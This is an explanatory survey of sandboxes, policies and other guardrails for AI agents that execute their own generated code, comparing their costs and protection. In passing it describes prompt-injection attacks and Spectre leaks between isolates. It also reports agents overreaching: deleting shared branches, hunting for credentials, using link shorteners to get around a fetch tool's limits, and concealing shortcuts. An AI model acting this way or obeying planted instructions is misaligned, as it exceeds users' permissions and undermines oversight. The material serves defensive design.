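# Guardrails for agents that execute generated code: trade-offs among flexibility, safety, ease of development and runtime efficiency

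## Agents that run the code they write, and what their guardrails trade

An AI agent is software that lets a language model carry out a task in steps. The model chooses an action, the surrounding program performs it, and the model receives the result before it chooses again. Some agents act by running action code, which is code that the model writes to carry out the task. The model writes a short program, a runtime such as a Python interpreter executes it, and the output or error message goes back to the model, which writes another program or reports that it has finished.

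An agent that runs the code it writes can reorganise or delete a thousand files in one step. Guardrails limit the damage by restricting the environment the code runs in, checking the code before it runs, setting rules about what it may do, or providing a way to undo what it did. Each guardrail makes the agent less useful, takes work to set up, or slows the task down.

### Action code and tool calls

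*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the loop a simple, general form. Every action the model takes is a piece of Python, and the interpreter's output, including any errors, becomes the model's next input. The main alternative is the tool call, in which the model outputs the name and arguments of one function that a developer defined in advance. The call follows a fixed format, usually JSON, and the surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model.

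Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* works through one office task both ways. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.) The question is which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budget in the third quarter, and three functions are available: one lists the team, one returns a person's expenses, one returns the budget for a given job level. With tool calls, the model asks for the team, then asks for expenses 20 times and gets 50 to 100 line items back each time, then asks for the budgets. More than 2,000 line items pile up in the text the model has to read, and it does the sums by reading them. With action code, the model writes one script, which in simplified form looks like this:

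```python
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    items = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if spent > limit:
        print(person["name"], spent, limit)
```

The interpreter does the arithmetic, and the model reads two or three names. Anthropic advises against using a script when the task needs only a single simple call or when the model should look at the intermediate results itself.

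Wang and colleagues give several reasons to expect code to suit models: training data contains a lot of it, it has built-in loops and conditions, it can use existing software packages, and it produces error messages without extra work. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, add that code leaves behind something the surrounding system can inspect and store, which a model's prose reasoning mostly does not. Recent models handle both code and JSON tool calls well. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, found that code matched or beat JSON in 11 of 14 models.

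A list of tools is itself a guardrail. If the developer supplies a function that reads expenses and none that edits them, the model cannot alter an expense record, even if it misreads the request. A Python script, by contrast, can open files, start other programs and contact the internet unless the runtime blocks it, so the developer has to work out what to restrict. But many coding agents have a tool that takes a shell command or a script as its argument (Patel and colleagues delivered their test scripts that way), and a list that includes such a tool restricts very little.

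### Xu's proposal: code inside a running application

*Every Software as an Agent* (Xu, 2025) takes action code further than most papers and identifies the trade-off between guardrails. When Xu wrote it in February 2025, agents operated ordinary applications in two main ways. An API-based agent calls functions that the application's developers wrote for it, so it can do only what they anticipated. A GUI-based agent looks at the screen and clicks, as a person would. It can in principle do anything a user can, but it must examine the screen again after each step, and its errors accumulate. According to Xu, agents at the time typically completed less than 20% of the tasks in desktop and phone benchmarks.

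Xu's alternative gives the model the application's source code and lets it inject new code into the running application. The injected code can use the application's functions, in-memory data, open files, databases and screen elements. In Xu's opening example, a text editor job that takes five steps on screen takes two lines of code. An action that works can become a permanent function, which turns it back into something like a tool call.

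The design has two parts, a code agent that writes the action code and an execution sandbox that runs it and returns errors or results. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which code can reach only the files, network and functions it has been given. This restriction conflicts with the purpose of the injected code, which is useful because it can reach into the application. Xu compares the arrangement to eBPF, a part of the Linux kernel that lets users load small programs into the kernel with limited access to its data. The comparison is slightly generous, because Linux checks each eBPF program before loading it and rejects any it cannot show to be safe, while Xu describes no such check in the prototype.

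Xu rated the three approaches with ticks and crosses, doubling the mark in two places. In words, the ratings come out as follows.

| | API-based | GUI-based | Injected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | good | poor | good |
| Range of tasks | poor | good | very good |
| Speed | good | poor | good |
| Safety | good | poor | very poor |
| Handles tasks with no on-screen control | yes | no | yes |
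| Works without the source code | no | yes | no |

These marks are Xu's judgements, not measurements, but Xu deserves credit for giving the worst mark in the table to the paper's own proposal, for safety.

The prototype had fewer than 200 lines of JavaScript and 300 of Python. It worked with applications built on Electron, a framework for making desktop programs with web technology. Xu tested it on a markdown editor and a music player, with five tasks for each, such as opening a new tab or playing the next song. GPT-4o completed eight of the ten tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o1 and o3-mini seven each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet six. Those models are long out of date, and ten tasks were too few to rank them.

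The failures remain more relevant. When the task was to raise the volume slightly, o3-mini first wrote code that looked for the volume setting in the wrong place, and the runtime returned an error. Its second program searched elsewhere and stopped with a message that it could not find the player. The third worked. The loop works best in cases like this, where an error prompts another attempt. In most of the failed tasks, the code ran without errors but did not do the job, so the agent stopped. No model managed to show the user's listening history, although o1 eventually wrote working code for it when Xu kept prompting by hand. This reliance on errors also matters for safety, because a program that empties the wrong folder can run without producing one.

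Xu discusses four safeguards. A sandbox cuts the action code off from memory, disk and network that the task does not need. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, could look for database changes, network access or calls to sensitive system functions, and a separate model could also review the code. Logs of everything the action code does would let someone find a bad action afterwards, and a snapshot taken before a risky step would let them roll back to the saved state. In rule-enforced generation, the developer states rules, such as no updates to the database, and prompting, training, filtering or restrictions on the model's output keep it from writing code that breaks them. Xu sees an advantage in this because the other checks can detect bad code but cannot correct it. However, Xu expects developers to find the rules hard to write and to end up writing them ad hoc.

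Xu writes that all of these "involve trade-offs between flexibility, safety, ease of development, and runtime efficiency", and that the best solution is likely to combine several, depending on what developers and users need. Xu does not measure the trade-offs or any combination. The ten tasks were scored only on completion, and Xu does not report trying to make the prototype do damage or comparing results with a safeguard on and off.

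### Measuring the four qualities

Flexibility is the range of legitimate tasks and programs the agent can still carry out under a guardrail. The obvious measure is the share of legitimate tasks it completes with the guardrail on, compared with the share it completes with the guardrail off. Safety depends on how often and how severely action code causes harm the user did not authorise. Counting the harmful actions a guardrail stops addresses frequency, but severity needs a separate judgement, since one deleted database is worse than many stray files.

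*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six harnesses for coding agents on 23 programming tasks, with misleading or malicious material planted in the task environments. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and decides which actions go ahead. In the same runs, separate automatic checks measured whether the agent had done the job and whether the attack had worked. Over 2,500 runs, all with the model GLM-5.2, the study compared results with each guardrail on and off.

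Cutting off the network reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8% and lowered task completion by 24.5 percentage points. On these tasks, a read-only mode reduced attack success much less, from 8.3% to 0.8%, and lowered completion more, by 34.0 points. Letting the agent skip confirmations raised task completion but also raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%. A list of forbidden commands reduced the effects of attacks and raised task completion, so guardrails do not always reduce flexibility. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues measured completion in the presence of attacks, and an agent that has not been diverted by an attack is more likely to finish its task.

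The good result for forbidden-command lists may not hold for attacks that weren't tested. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including one on ShellSieve, a system that uses a language model to search for ways around such lists and runs each bypass to test it. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 lists from GitHub proved fragile, depending on the class of bypass.

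When a guardrail judges actions one at a time, the same two qualities can be measured as error rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. A guardrail that blocks nothing has a false positive rate of zero, and one that blocks everything has a false negative rate of zero, so either rate is nearly useless without the other.

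Guardrails that block an abnormal action can also disrupt the rest of the agent's job. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes guardrails learned from the past misbehaviour of coding agents, and its reviewers compared runs with and without them. They found 129 cases in which the guardrails prevented an abnormal action. In 29 of these, the agent also left undone some harmless work that it could have finished. In a further 25 cases, lost work was the only effect. The guardrails introduced new abnormal behaviour in 6 cases, and one more case showed both lost work and new abnormal behaviour. A count of blocked actions would not show any of these side effects.

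Ease of development is how little work developers and users must do to set up, configure and maintain a guardrail. It has no settled measure, but hours of setup, the number of rules to write and the number of approval prompts per task are all reasonable candidates. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that rule-based detectors take extensive human effort and generalise poorly. Approval prompts move the effort from the developer to the user. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a single request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command or outside call. This effort becomes a safety problem when people write a rule wrongly or stop reading what they approve. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the review depended on a sound rule-writer.

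Runtime efficiency is how little time, memory and model usage a guardrail adds while the agent works, and it is the easiest of the four to measure. The guard model in *StepGuard* (2026) took 599.9 milliseconds and 195.5 tokens (the word fragments models read and write) for each action it checked. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, that came to 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total time. The AgentGuard rules lengthened an average run from 93.3 to 97.0 seconds. Both delays look modest because the agent's own model is slow. In a script that makes thousands of function calls, a 600-millisecond check on every call would add ten minutes per thousand calls, which is one reason designers care where in the process a check sits.

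### When a guardrail acts

The information a guardrail can use depends on when it acts. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) sorts guardrails by whether they act before, during or after execution. Rule-enforced generation acts even earlier, while the model is still writing the code.

While the model is writing code, a guardrail has only the request and the unfinished text to work with. Instructions and training can steer the model away from dangerous code, and constrained decoding can go further by removing forbidden continuations from the model's options at each token. Constrained decoding works only for rules that can be stated as limits on text, so it can enforce "never call the delete function" but not "never delete anything the user still needs."

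Once the program is complete, a checker can read all of it before any of it runs. Static analysis, approval prompts and reviews by a second model can all be used at this stage. Verification in general means checking that code or its effects meet a stated property before accepting the effects. However, the checker may not know what values the variables will hold when the program runs. If a line deletes the folder named by a variable, the checker may be unable to tell whether that is a temporary folder or the user's photographs.

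At run time, guardrails can inspect the actual folder name, web address or payment. A sandbox can refuse access to it, and a policy (a set of explicit rules for which actions are allowed, denied or sent to a person) can stop just the call that breaks a rule. But the program's earlier lines have already taken effect by then, so a refusal can leave the job half done.

After the code has run, tests and logs show what it did, and rollback can restore files or a database. But rollback cannot recall a sent email or a leaked password. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) cites such irreversible effects as a reason to stop an action rather than clean up after it. It also warns against relying on runtime checks when an agent has broad access from the start, because filtering alone usually cannot make such an agent safe.

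Working systems therefore tend to combine several guardrails and make them stricter as the stakes rise. Fu and colleagues describe three tiers of permission. An agent may read and search freely, and it may edit, install and test inside an isolated workspace. It needs a person's approval for anything involving the open network, credentials, deployment or destructive file operations. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists similar guardrails, plus spending caps and dry runs. It notes that stricter rules prevent catastrophes but also block harmless edge cases, and suggests policies that tighten when the system is uncertain or detects a possible attack.

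### Four sources of harm

Guardrails also have to handle agents that go wrong for different reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's own coding agent, distinguishes four such reasons.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how much an action will affect. For example, it might wipe a shared resource after mistaking it for a test copy. Overreach happens when the agent understands the goal but does more to achieve it than the user would approve. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and it moved to delete the ones on the shared server as well. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials.

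In prompt injection, an outsider tries to divert an agent from its user's task by planting instructions in material the agent reads. Zhu and colleagues cite a case involving Cline, an open-source coding agent. Instructions hidden in bug report titles led to the execution of shell commands in a copy of the project's system for sorting incoming reports.

The remaining source is a model pursuing its own ends. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not see this in practice. Its Alignment Science Blog has since presented case studies in which models disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model or shape an evaluation. Anthropic produced these cases under controlled conditions, so they show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

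Overreach has the longest record. Rashidi reports that agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting, and that none of the access-control papers in the review addressed the problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The link-shortening case is a particular problem for guardrail designers because the agent treated the guardrail as another obstacle to its task.

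In practice, it is hard to tell whether an agent that overreaches is only trying to finish its task or is pursuing ends of its own. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and 25 of them combined overreach with some form of deception. An agent that hides a shortcut could be doing either, and the record of its actions would look much the same. The catalogue draws mostly on companies' own reports and on tests run by the people who compiled it, so it doesn't show how often such incidents occur.

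Anthropic blocks the action whichever of the four causes is behind it, which is enough when the action is plainly dangerous. How well other guardrails work depends more on the cause. A written instruction to be careful may prevent an honest mistake, but text planted by an attacker can contradict it. Cutting off the network stops a leak regardless of its cause, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong records with a password its user supplied. Asking the agent to explain each step helps a reviewer catch a misunderstanding, but a model with its own goals could write explanations that serve those goals.

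## Cloudflare's isolates: small programs in a fast, narrow sandbox

Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network for delivering and protecting websites, sells a sandbox that starts out almost empty. Action code running in it has no disk, no shell and, in the usual setup, no internet connection. The code can call the functions the developer passes in and do calculations with the results. Because the sandbox contains so little, it starts quickly and the code has little to damage, but a lot of ordinary software will not run in it.

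### From a list of tools to one program

*Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, September 2025) describes a new way for agents to use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which services describe their functions to agents. An agent connected to several MCP servers normally reads a description of every function and calls the functions one at a time. Code Mode converts the descriptions into TypeScript, a form of JavaScript that specifies the type of data each function takes and returns. The model reads the TypeScript and uses a single tool to run the code it writes.

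After the model writes a script, such as the one for the travel-budget task, Cloudflare's software runs it in a new isolate, returns whatever the script printed and discards the isolate.

An isolate is a separate instance of a language engine, with its own memory, inside a shared process. Cloudflare's isolates use V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, and they were running customers' programs (which Cloudflare calls Workers) for years before Code Mode. Agents needed one more thing, a way for a running Worker to start another from code that a model had only just written. That feature, Dynamic Workers, entered open beta on March 24, 2026, with Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta* (2026). In simplified form, the developer's program starts the sandbox like this:

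```js
const worker = env.LOADER.load({
  mainModule: "agent.js",
  modules: { "agent.js": codeFromModel },
  env: { EXPENSES: readOnlyExpenses },
  globalOutbound: null
});
```

The second and third lines supply the model's script. The fourth gives the script one object it may use, and the fifth blocks its network access.

### Access through objects

When the script calls a function on `EXPENSES`, the call goes from the isolate to the developer's own program. That program holds the password for the expense system, makes the real request and sends back the answer, so the script never has the password. Cloudflare calls such an object a binding. It works as a capability, an unforgeable permission to perform a specific operation. Like a list of tools, it limits the script to the functions the developer chose to include. Cloudflare's *Security model* gives the example of an object that stands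 for a folder. It would let a program open files and subfolders, but it would have no function for moving up to the parent folder.

Varda and Pai argue that allowing network access and filtering the traffic is harder than blocking access, because the filter has to distinguish legitimate requests from others and the model has to predict which ones will fail. For libraries that need ordinary web requests, Cloudflare's *Egress control* describes a gateway, written by the developer, that receives every request from the isolate and can block it, log it or add a password before sending it on.

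Code Mode's own package blocks outside connections by default, according to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, but the lower-level interface shown above does not. If the developer leaves out the network setting, the last one shown, the isolate inherits the network access of the program that started it. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers* says this usually means access to the whole public internet. The script would run normally with or without the setting, so a developer could easily miss the mistake.

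An object can also give very broad access. Carey's February 2026 follow-up, *Code Mode*, describes a server that opens Cloudflare's entire programming interface to agents, with more than 2,500 kinds of request. The model has one tool that runs code to search the interface's documentation and another that runs code to send any of those requests. The real limit is the permissions the user approves when connecting. If they include changing firewall rules, a script can change those rules even from inside a perfectly sealed isolate.

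Varda and Pai write that the model "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys". That is true as long as no function returns the keys, but the script can still misuse the access they provide. It can also leak data without network access, for instance by reading private records through one object and posting them to a chat room through another.

### Speed, price and tokens

According to Varda, Pai and Gupta, in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory. They say this is about 100 times faster than "a typical container" and uses 10 to 100 times less memory. A container is a group of processes that have their own view of files and network but share the host's operating system kernel. The comparison is with a container that takes hundreds of milliseconds to start and uses hundreds of megabytes of memory, but they name no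 product and give no benchmark.

One person waiting for an agent would hardly notice the difference, because the model usually takes far longer to write the script. It matters more to a company running millions of scripts. The speed also improves safety. When containers are slow, developers are tempted to reuse one for several tasks, and files or data left over from one task can reach the next. Isolates make it affordable to give every script a new sandbox. Since May 26, 2026, Cloudflare has charged $0.002 for each one-off script after the first 1,000 a month, plus computing time. The charge for 10,000 extra scripts would be $20, probably much less than the cost of using the model to write them.

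Varda and colleagues also say that Code Mode can cut token use by 81%. The figure appears to come from a single demonstration by Cloudflare's Rita Kozlov, described in WorkOS's *Cloudflare* (2025). Two agents had to create 31 calendar events, a task that suits loops very well. One made more than 30 separate tool calls, while the other wrote a loop and used 81% fewer tokens. With only one event to create, the saving was 32%, and the tool-calling agent put the event in the wrong year because, unlike a script, it could not look up the date.

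Carey reports an even larger reduction, 99.9%. The two tools take up about 1,000 tokens, while a server that describes every request as a separate tool would take up 1.17 million. But the larger server is hypothetical, and Carey says its descriptions would not fit in the context window of the most advanced models. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that searches for relevant tools and loads only those. Carey discusses that method but gives no token count for it.

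### Programs that do not fit

The isolates run JavaScript, Python and WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that many other languages can compile to. Varda and colleagues call the need to write JavaScript the "only catch", reasoning that models write every major language well. But much existing software is still unavailable, because the isolates don't accept native programs, which are compiled for a particular processor and operating system. An agent therefore can't call git, a video converter or a C compiler as it would from a shell. JavaScript packages can work if the developer bundles them with the script first, but those that depend on functions of Node.js, the usual environment for running JavaScript outside a browser, will fail because Code Mode's sandbox leaves those functions out.

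Workers have no disk of their own and no multithreading, and Code Mode stops a script after 30 seconds unless the developer changes the limit. Training a model, running a long test suite and keeping a server open are jobs for another kind of sandbox, such as the containers Cloudflare also sells. For scripts that need to edit text files, Cloudflare offers a virtual file system. The agent calls functions to search and replace text, and if one write in a batch fails, the file system rolls back the earlier ones.

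Developers who want Python have two close alternatives. They can compile the standard Python interpreter to WebAssembly, which confines it to a block of memory controlled by the host program. The model can then write ordinary Python, but packages partly written in C work only if someone has compiled those parts for WebAssembly. Python code in Workers also runs through WebAssembly, but Cloudflare warns that it starts much more slowly than JavaScript and recommends JavaScript for one-off scripts. Developers can instead use a restricted interpreter, which runs only chosen parts of Python and might exclude opening files or importing packages. CaMeL, a research system for defending agents against prompt injection, uses one. A restricted interpreter gives the developer close control over each operation, but the model will sometimes write valid Python that the interpreter cannot run.

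### The developer's work

If a service already has an MCP server or a machine-readable description of its interface, Cloudflare's software generates the TypeScript, and setup takes a few lines. However, the script can then use everything the service offers. To restrict it, developers have to write a wrapper containing only the permitted functions. In Varda and colleagues' chat room example, the wrapper lets the script read recent messages, subscribe to new ones and post a message. They argue that writing this is easier than filtering web requests, because a filter has to interpret every header and parameter correctly. Developers must also extend the wrapper whenever the agent needs a new function. Nordic APIs' *How Code Mode Builds on MCP for Agent Tooling* adds that developers may have to debug the generated code and that the method ties them to one language and runtime.

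A developer can mark a function as needing the user's permission. When a script reaches that function, Code Mode records the request and ends the run. If the user agrees, Code Mode reruns the script from the top, returning the recorded results of calls that already went through instead of repeating them. The user can therefore approve a request hours later. The script must make exactly the same calls in the same order on the rerun, so a script that depends on the clock or a random number can fail unless it records that value in a special step. Code Mode can also undo a call, but only if the developer has written a function to reverse it.

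The code mode in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, pauses scripts differently. One option runs JavaScript in QuickJS, a small engine compiled to WebAssembly, and saves a snapshot of the engine's state so the script can resume where it stopped. As in Cloudflare's system, each call to an outside tool goes back through the agent's normal approval rules.

### Thousands of customers in one process

Isolates are light because they share a process. Cloudflare estimates that giving each customer a separate process could easily raise processor use tenfold. Schwarzl and Pedersen write in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that tens of thousands of customers can share one process. The operating system does little to keep programs in the same process apart, so V8 has to do most of that job. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in the software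 that separates virtual machines. According to the V8 team, 60% of the Chrome exploits caught in use between 2021 and 2023 began with a V8 bug.

In 2024 and early 2025, Schwarzl and Pedersen tested the separation between Workers on Cloudflare's live network, using Workers that they controlled. They used Spectre, a type of attack that infers the contents of memory from the side effects of the processor running instructions early on a guess. One Worker read a secret from another at up to 12 bits per second with 99% accuracy, compared with 120 bits per hour in an earlier attack. At the new rate, an attacker who had already found a 256-bit key in memory could read it in a little over 20 seconds. Cloudflare's existing defence, which moved suspicious Workers into separate processes, did not stop the attack.

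Cloudflare has since blocked that attack and says it found no sign that anyone had used it. In *Safe in the sandbox*, Corry and Gupta describe an added defence that gives each isolate's memory one of about 12 hardware keys. A bug that let one isolate read another's memory would then trigger a hardware trap unless both had the same key, which gives protection in 92% of cases. To defend against one common type of attack, Cloudflare never gives neighbouring isolates the same key. It also installs V8 security fixes within 24 hours, keeps free-plan customers out of processes used by its largest customers, and runs each process inside a second sandbox with no disk or network access. Schwarzl and Pedersen still describe the new defences as incomplete protection against Spectre.

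How much this matters depends on the source of harm. A model that misunderstands its task is very unlikely to write a working Spectre attack by accident, so an isolate is a strong barrier against honest mistakes and most overreach. It is a weaker barrier against a skilled attacker, who doesn't even need the agent, since anyone can open a Cloudflare account and run a Worker. A generated script in a one-off Dynamic Worker is also close to secrets, because it usually runs on the same thread as the program that started it, and that program often holds the passwords.

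### Testing code against tool calls

Like Wang and colleagues, Varda and Pai expect code to suit models because the training data contains so much of it. Varda and Pai add that models have seen only a small, artificial set of tool calls, but they gave no benchmark results comparing the two. Before Code Mode, researchers had models write Python to do arithmetic, and in 2024 Wang and colleagues extended this to actions in general, calling it CodeAct. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, adopted their design.

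In July 2026, *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested what happens when a coding agent's only tool is one for running code. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 each attempted 93 computation tasks, such as data processing and numerical work, and 100 tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in open-source software. The agents did every task three times in each of three setups: with their normal tools, with a shell and reading tools but no editing tools, and with a single tool that ran Python and shell commands. The table gives the change in cost with the single tool, compared with the cheaper of the other two setups.

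| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | −24.6% | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Changes to existing software | +14.4% (not significant) | −19.9% |

Success rates differed by less than three percentage points, and none of the differences were significant, so the choice of tools affected cost much more than success. Claude lost its advantage on SWE-bench partly because it had to write a Python script for every file edit, which raised its output by 40%. Much of the extra cost came from tasks it failed. On tasks that succeeded in all three setups, the cost difference shrank to 4.1%. Codex saved money by combining several lookups in one script and printing only the parts it needed.

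These results support a weaker claim than Cloudflare's. All three setups could run code, so the experiment doesn't compare code with JSON calls, and the tasks involved no outside services. Yang and colleagues also switched off permission prompts and sandboxes, so the measured costs don't include those of any guardrail. The restriction on Codex was only an instruction in the prompt, though Codex rarely broke it. Their code tool also kept its variables between calls, and they write that the savings collapse without this. A fresh isolate has nothing in memory from the last one, so an agent that needs several scripts has to fetch its data again or store it elsewhere.

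*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, February 2026) tests a setup closer to Cloudflare's. It compares ordinary MCP calls with generated programs on 34 tasks involving 10 MCP servers, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which are now well out of date. On average, the programs used fewer tokens and less time. They finished most tasks in a single run, while tool calls often took dozens of turns. A few code runs took unusually long, mainly because the agent spent time searching for tools.

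Code and tool calls produced work of similar quality, except on some tasks that involved three servers, where the program sometimes left out a condition that an agent working step by step could have noticed and corrected. Code did best when the agent could plan the steps in advance, as in calculations or many independent lookups. Tool calls sometimes did better on Wikipedia and Reddit tasks, where the agent had to read one result before deciding what to look for next. This fits Anthropic's advice to avoid scripts when the model should see the intermediate results. A developer can offer an agent both options.

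### Attacks that stay inside the sandbox

Felendler and colleagues also list 16 types of attack on agents that run code. They tried four, using a test database of users and the doors each user could open, and all four worked.

In the first, a planted instruction made the model reverse the user's condition, so a request for the people with access to door C returned people with access to other doors. In the second, a function's documentation included an instruction to make a second call that broke the connection, and the agent rewrote its program endlessly. In the third, a function returned the wrong person's passkey, and the program looked up that person's doors and reported success. In the fourth, an error message included an instruction to create an administrator account with full access, and the agent's next program did so before running the user's query.

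None of these attacks had to break out of the sandbox. Felendler and colleagues consider the last two specific to code execution, which seems too strong. An agent that makes tool calls also reads error messages and passes one function's output to another, so similar tricks could work on it. The difference with code is that a program can finish a whole chain of steps before the model sees any intermediate results.

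A Cloudflare isolate would stop the fourth attack if the developer had left out the functions for adding users and granting access, or had made them require approval. It would not stop the first or the third, because those programs only read data they had permission to read. Felendler and colleagues added a check of the code before it runs and a separate model that looks for planted instructions in tool descriptions, results and error messages. With these in place, all four attacks failed in every trial, but no trial involved an attacker who knew about the defences.

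## Containers, virtual machines and process sandboxes: measured cost and user effort

Coding agents need programs that Cloudflare's isolates cannot run, such as git, compilers and test suites. Developers usually run them in a process sandbox, a container, gVisor or a microVM. These sandboxes accept most Linux programs, so they give the agent far more flexibility than isolates do. They differ in how well they protect the host (the computer they run on) and in how much time and work they take.

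### Where each boundary lies

A program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, contact a website or start another program. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a program that exploits a kernel bug may be able to take over everything else.

A process sandbox runs action code as an ordinary process on the host, and the kernel refuses some of its requests. Claude Code's built-in sandbox works this way. On Linux, the Landlock feature limits the files and network ports a process can use, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Every allowed call still goes to the host's kernel and could trigger a bug there. gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes such code as "only one system call away from host compromise". The rules also have to fit the particular program, because a filter loose enough for all software leaves most of the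 kernel exposed.

Code in a container has its own view of files and processes, so it cannot read the user's documents unless the user shares them. But all containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a flaw in it exposes them all, as Ghosh (2026) points out in *Tracekit Box*.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel in between. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that handles the code's system calls itself. If the code asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a private table and answers without involving the host. If the code needs something from outside, such as a shared file, the Sentry or a helper process makes a separate, limited request. To break out, an attacker has to exploit a bug in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel.

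With the second kernel, software that depends on a feature the Sentry lacks will not work properly, and system calls take longer. Reading and writing memory adds no overhead, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, so long calculations slow down less than programs that constantly open files. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes an agent system for healthcare, reports an overhead of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20 to 40% for reading files in sequence. Model calls in that system took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would hardly notice the overhead.

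A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly. The processor keeps its memory separate from the host's, and code inside can reach the host only through the software that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker, microVM software from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, limits this access by providing only a network device, a storage device and a one-button keyboard for resetting. AWS reports a start-up time of under 125 milliseconds.

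| | What separates the code from the host | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Rules that the host's kernel enforces | Every system call the rules allow |
| Container | A separate view of files, network and processes | Much of the host's kernel |
| gVisor | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program | The few host calls that gVisor makes |
| MicroVM | A second kernel behind a hardware boundary | The virtual machine software and its devices |

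Security engineers generally regard virtual machines as the strongest of the four. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system safer, because the code that emulates devices can also have bugs. Google develops gVisor and so has an interest in that argument, but it is a fair warning against ranking products by type alone. Neither gVisor nor a microVM stops Spectre-style attacks without further defences in the host.

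Capable agents have escaped both containers and virtual machines, as Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) note in *Airlock*. But an agent often doesn't need to escape to do damage, because the user has already given it the access it needs. Ghosh points to its network access, credentials and way of returning finished work.

### Sandlock: confining each command

An agent on a developer's computer may install packages, run tests and start short scripts dozens of times a minute. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source process sandbox for Linux that can confine each of these commands separately. Wang's company, Multikernel Technologies, develops it. Sandlock needs no administrator rights and no image, the bundle of files a container starts from.

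Sandlock handles a rule differently depending on whether it can be settled before the command runs. A developer can decide in advance which folders a command may read, where it may write, which ports it may use and which system calls it never needs. Sandlock gives these fixed rules to Landlock and seccomp before the command starts, and the kernel enforces them with almost no delay.

Other decisions depend on values that exist only while the command runs, such as the web address it is requesting or the arguments of a program it is about to start. The kernel then pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The supervisor can allow the call, refuse it or carry it out on the command's behalf. If the supervisor cannot decide reliably, Sandlock refuses the call.

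A program can change its request after the supervisor has checked it. For example, once the supervisor has approved a connection to a permitted address, another thread in the program could overwrite the address before the kernel reads it. Sandlock prevents this by copying the address, checking the copy and using it to make the connection.

The supervisor also lets a developer tighten the rules partway through a job. A job that needs the internet to install packages may not need it to run the tests afterwards, so the developer can write a short function that detects when the test program starts and cuts off the network for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on the same function to block programs by name, since malicious code can rename a program or do the same work another way.

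Sandlock lets developers chain commands that have different permissions. In one example, the first command reads a private file and passes its contents to a second, which has no access to the file's folder. An attacker who took over the second command would get only what the first had passed on. But Sandlock does not check what the commands pass to each other, and the developer has to work out how to divide the job safely. Sandlock can also hold back file changes until the user accepts them.

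Wang and Zheng give these approximate start-up times:

| Sandbox | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Firejail or bubblewrap (other process sandboxes) | 30 ms |
| Firecracker (microVM) | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights (container) | 300 ms |

The benchmark covered only Sandlock and Docker, so the middle three figures are a rougher guide. A command that printed a short text took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, 5 of them due to the sandbox, and roughly 260 milliseconds in Docker, about 44 times as long. The Docker test used the ordinary version, which runs with administrator rights.

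Tests of a longer-running program used Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. Redis handled about 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 with no sandbox, a gap smaller than the normal variation between runs. In Docker it reached about 76% of its unsandboxed speed.

The Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, which the kernel enforces on its own. In a separate test, the supervisor had to handle every network message, and the typical round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, while Docker added no delay. The increase is negligible in a call to a model but could add up in a program that exchanges many small messages with a local service.

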